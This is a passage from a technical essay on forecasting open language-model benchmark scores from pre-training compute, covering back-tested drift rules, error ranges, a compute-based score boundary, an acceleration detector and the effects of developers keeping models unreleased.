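| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.2× | 1.0× | 2.1× |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 6.4× | 1.3× | 1.9× |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 1.4× | 1.3× | 1.3× |

The typical error across all seven (averaged on a logarithmic scale) was a factor of 2.2 with a drift of 3× per year, 2.5 with no drift, 3.1 with a drift of 10× per year, and 3.2 with the family's own average.

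The developer's own record therefore gave the worst predictions of the three, partly because the rule converts it to a yearly rate. DeepSeek's first jump took only five months, so applying the same pace to the 18 months between V3 and V4 overshot almost fourfold. Averaging per generation, regardless of the time between releases, cuts the typical error to 2.5, which is no better than assuming no drift.

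The ranking of the other two rules is fragile. Excluding the two switches to a mixture of experts, assuming no drift has the smallest typical error, at 1.6 against 1.7 for the field-wide rate. Seven forecasts are too few to separate rules that close, and forecasts within a family aren't independent because they share models. The test also isn't fully blind, because the slope comes from a 2026 study whose data include several of these models.

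Alibaba released Qwen3.5 ten months after Qwen3, which allows a partial extra check. A drift of 3× per year would be 2.5× over ten months, within the 2.3× to 4.5× estimated from MMLU-Pro. But a prediction of no drift would have been nearly right for the small models on new text in *Uncheatable Eval*.

Other forecasts don't use compute. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) back-tests six methods and favours one that first predicts a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, from its release date, then predicts its benchmark score from that rating. The paper describes forecasts made directly from compute or date as either less accurate or not systematically tested. The favoured method needs only public information, even for closed models. But it forecasts the performance of the best model available at a given time, so its forecast would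 be the same whether a particular developer had declared 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP.

### The example with the measured spread

The worked example assumed a factor of 3, which can be replaced with the measured shifts. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) modelled progress as a random walk with drift, in which each step is an average gain plus random variation. They derived how large forecast errors should be and tested the result by using earlier data to forecast later, already known values for 53 technologies.

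In a simplified version with independent steps, an outsider who has seen m steps and forecasts n steps ahead has an error with standard deviation

s × √(n + n²/m)

where s is the standard deviation of a single step. The first term under the root comes from surprises still to come, and the second from not knowing the average gain exactly.

The next table applies this to the log₁₀ drifts of ten generation changes, leaving out minor updates such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek V3.2. The ranges are meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and they allow for the uncertainty in estimating s from only three or four steps. The old curve still predicts 50%.

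| Basis | Average drift | Factor either way | Forecast | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed in the example | 4× | 3 | 62% | 52–70% |
| DeepSeek's four shifts | 2.0× | 1.8 | 56% | 51–60% |
| Qwen's three shifts | 2.0× | 10 | 56% | 37–74% |
| Llama's three shifts | 2.2× | 18 | 57% | 33–78% |
| All ten shifts | 2.0× | 3.3 | 56% | 46–66% |

The averages are almost the same for all three developers, but the ranges differ greatly. Llama's and Qwen's ranges are wide mainly because each developer has only three shifts, one of them very large.

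DeepSeek's shifts probably vary more than their narrow range suggests. Each shift compares two single models, so it includes the scatter of both. Even with the lower 5-fold gap for base models, scatter alone should give measured shifts a standard deviation of about 2.4×, but DeepSeek's is only 1.4×. Either its flagship models scatter much less than base models in general, or the four shifts were close together by chance.

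The pooled range is the most sensible default, and it doesn't need to be widened for scatter because the measured shifts already include it. Scatter alone could produce their standard deviation of 2.3×, so little can be learned about steadiness from one pair of models per generation. The recipes may still have improved by different amounts, since the two largest shifts have known causes.

An 80% range covers results within a factor of 3.3 of the 3×-per-year forecast. It would have contained five of the seven back-test results, missing Maverick and, narrowly, Qwen3. That is about the expected share, although the range was estimated from many of the same shifts. A 90% range needs a factor of 4.8, and an 80% range for a forecast two generations ahead needs a factor of 5.7.

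All this assumes the old curve is right at 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer's earlier models used much less compute, uncertainty about the slope widens the range further.

Based on the pooled range, only a score below about 46% would suggest that a model is unusually weak for its compute. A score of 50% would be unremarkable, even though it is below the central forecast.

### Why the top scores can look stable

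A large study by Zhang and colleagues seems to rule out much drift. They asked what score a developer can expect from a given pre-training budget after good post-training, and whether that score changes over time. They took thousands of post-trained open models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and split them into four periods: everything up to June 2024, then each of the three quarters through March 2025.

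For each benchmark and period, they fitted an S-shaped curve of score against the logarithm of the base model's compute, placed so that 98% of models fall below it. They penalised each point of score by which a model exceeded the curve 49 times as heavily as each point by which a model fell short of it. They chose the 98th percentile over the highest score because the highest score tends to rise as more people submit models, and a single contaminated model can set it.

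At 10²⁴ FLOP, the resulting boundary is 83% on IFEval (following instructions), 70% on BBH, 56% on MMLU-Pro, 54% on both MATH Level 5 and MuSR, and 42% on GPQA.

They then tested each boundary on the next period's models, within the range of compute that both periods covered. If nothing has changed, 98% of the new models should still fall below the boundary. The coverage error is the difference between the actual share and 98%. It stayed within 2 percentage points on BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR. In the earliest test, too many new models landed above the boundary on MATH Level 5 and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval. The MATH Level 5 boundary kept advancing.

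Zhang and colleagues evaluated 2,400 further models released between April 2024 and March 2026. The best results still fell below the old boundaries, with exceptions mainly in mathematics, where most of the advance came from the models with the most compute.

These results are compatible with several-fold progress per year. The tests mostly span three months, and a rate of 3× per year gives only 1.3× in that time, or 0.09 logits on MMLU-Pro. Coverage also depends on how many models cross the boundary, not on how far scores move. If scores at a given compute have a standard deviation of about 0.5 logits, as Mertens and colleagues found, raising every score by 0.09 logits would increase the share of models above the old boundary only from 2% to 3.1%. Three months at 6× per year would raise it to 4.0%, the edge of the 2-point band. A full year at 3× would raise it to nearly 10%, so longer gaps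 between fitting and testing would be much more informative.

Coverage error can also be small for a poor boundary. A flat line that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 percentage points across the six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve. A boundary that is much too high can have an error of at most 2 points, because only 2% of models should lie above it.

The later check covers two years but provides little evidence about new recipes. Zhang and colleagues list the base models behind 1,346 of the additional models, and at least 78% of them build on bases from 2024 or earlier, such as Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2. New fine-tunes of old bases provide no evidence of how much pre-training has improved since. Only about 13% clearly use newer bases, and these are small: a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, a 1-billion Gemma 3 and a 3-billion SmolLM3.

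In their own longer comparison, they estimate that the MMLU-Pro boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 15% at the start of their data to 52% at the end, and the MATH Level 5 boundary from 3% to 94%. Some of the rise comes from more training data, because these figures hold model size fixed but not compute. But at the middle slope, going from LLaMA 13B's 1 trillion tokens to Qwen3's 36 trillion would raise the MMLU-Pro boundary from 15% to only about 25%. That conversion is rough this close to the guessing level, but 25% is still far below 52%.

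The boundary pools every developer, so it can't replace a family's own curve, but it is a useful upper check on a forecast for a finished open model over the next few months. Regular refitting needn't use the full evaluation budget, since Zhang and colleagues recovered nearly the same boundaries with about 20% of it.

### Signs that a calibration has expired

The back-test failed worst where the recipe changed in a way outsiders could see. Several kinds of change should make a forecaster widen the range or start again:

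- A new architecture. The switch to a mixture of experts produced the two largest misses. Not every redesign does this: DeepSeek split V4.1-Flash into an encoder and a decoder, mainly to make it cheaper to run, and the forecast was still close.
- A changed data source. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on images from the start, with seven text-only tokens for every multimodal one, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. Counting only the text-only tokens would raise its measured drift by a factor of 1.14. A bigger shift in the mix would make old and new compute hard to compare.
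- Heavy distillation. A teacher can lift one generation well above the old curve, and the next may not repeat the gain. The stage matters too. *DeepSeek-V4* describes replacing a mixed reinforcement-learning stage with distillation from specialist models, which affects the finished models but leaves the base models' curve intact.
- A move to closed weights, or to thinner disclosure, as with Alibaba's flagships after Qwen3. Without token counts, an outsider can't tell whether the old curve still applies.
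- More reasoning training. DeepSeek's V4 models have three settings for how long they reason, so one pre-training run leads to several different scores. A curve fitted to base models predicts none of them.

Reasoning training has already made one forecast too low. Ho and colleagues extended the trend in the best models' capabilities from September 2024, and the projection slightly underestimated the following year's capabilities. Every model that set a new high after that date was a reasoning model. They deliberately chose a starting point as close to the worst case as possible.

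They also built a detector for such accelerations. It fits two connected straight lines to the capability scores of the best models over time, estimating where the lines meet from the data, and flags an acceleration if the later slope is at least twice the earlier one. To test it, they simulated models and benchmarks with a known acceleration. With moderate noise and every model speeding up, the detector caught a doubling within two to three months. Noise mattered far more than the size of the acceleration. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long.

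Detecting an acceleration that quickly also produces false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, the detector raised an alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If a real doubling occurred in one period out of ten and the detector always caught it, 100 periods would produce 10 true alarms and about 34 false ones, so less than a quarter of the alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend the detector only as a prompt for further investigation.

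On real data, the detector placed a break in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 capability units per year, a factor of 1.95 and just short of the threshold. The break came several months before the first reasoning models, so those models can't fully explain it.

The detector doesn't test efficiency directly, because capabilities also improve faster when developers increase compute faster. It also needs far more models than a single family provides. For one developer, a cruder but more practical rule is to stop using the old drift when a new base model falls outside the forecast's 90% range, and to wait until a second model from that generation shows whether the first was an exception.

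### Models kept private

The forecast uses only models that developers chose to release. If a developer abandons weak training runs, its public record looks steadier than its actual results, and the forecast range will be too narrow for a model that an outsider hears about before the developer decides whether to release it. If the developer keeps its strongest models for internal use, the public curve is too low.

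If a developer's efficiency improves 3× per year and it holds a finished model back for six months, its latest recipe will be about 1.7 times as efficient as that model's by the time outsiders can measure the model. A steady delay has little effect on forecasts of the next release because it shifts every generation by the same amount. But if the developer starts holding models for longer, its progress will appear to slow even if its research hasn't.

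An outsider can't predict a private model's score from the curve for the developer's earlier models unless the developer declares how much compute the new model used. With that figure, the outsider can forecast a plausible score under the test conditions used for the earlier models, but not the score the developer gets in-house from the same model with more post-training, longer reasoning or better tools.
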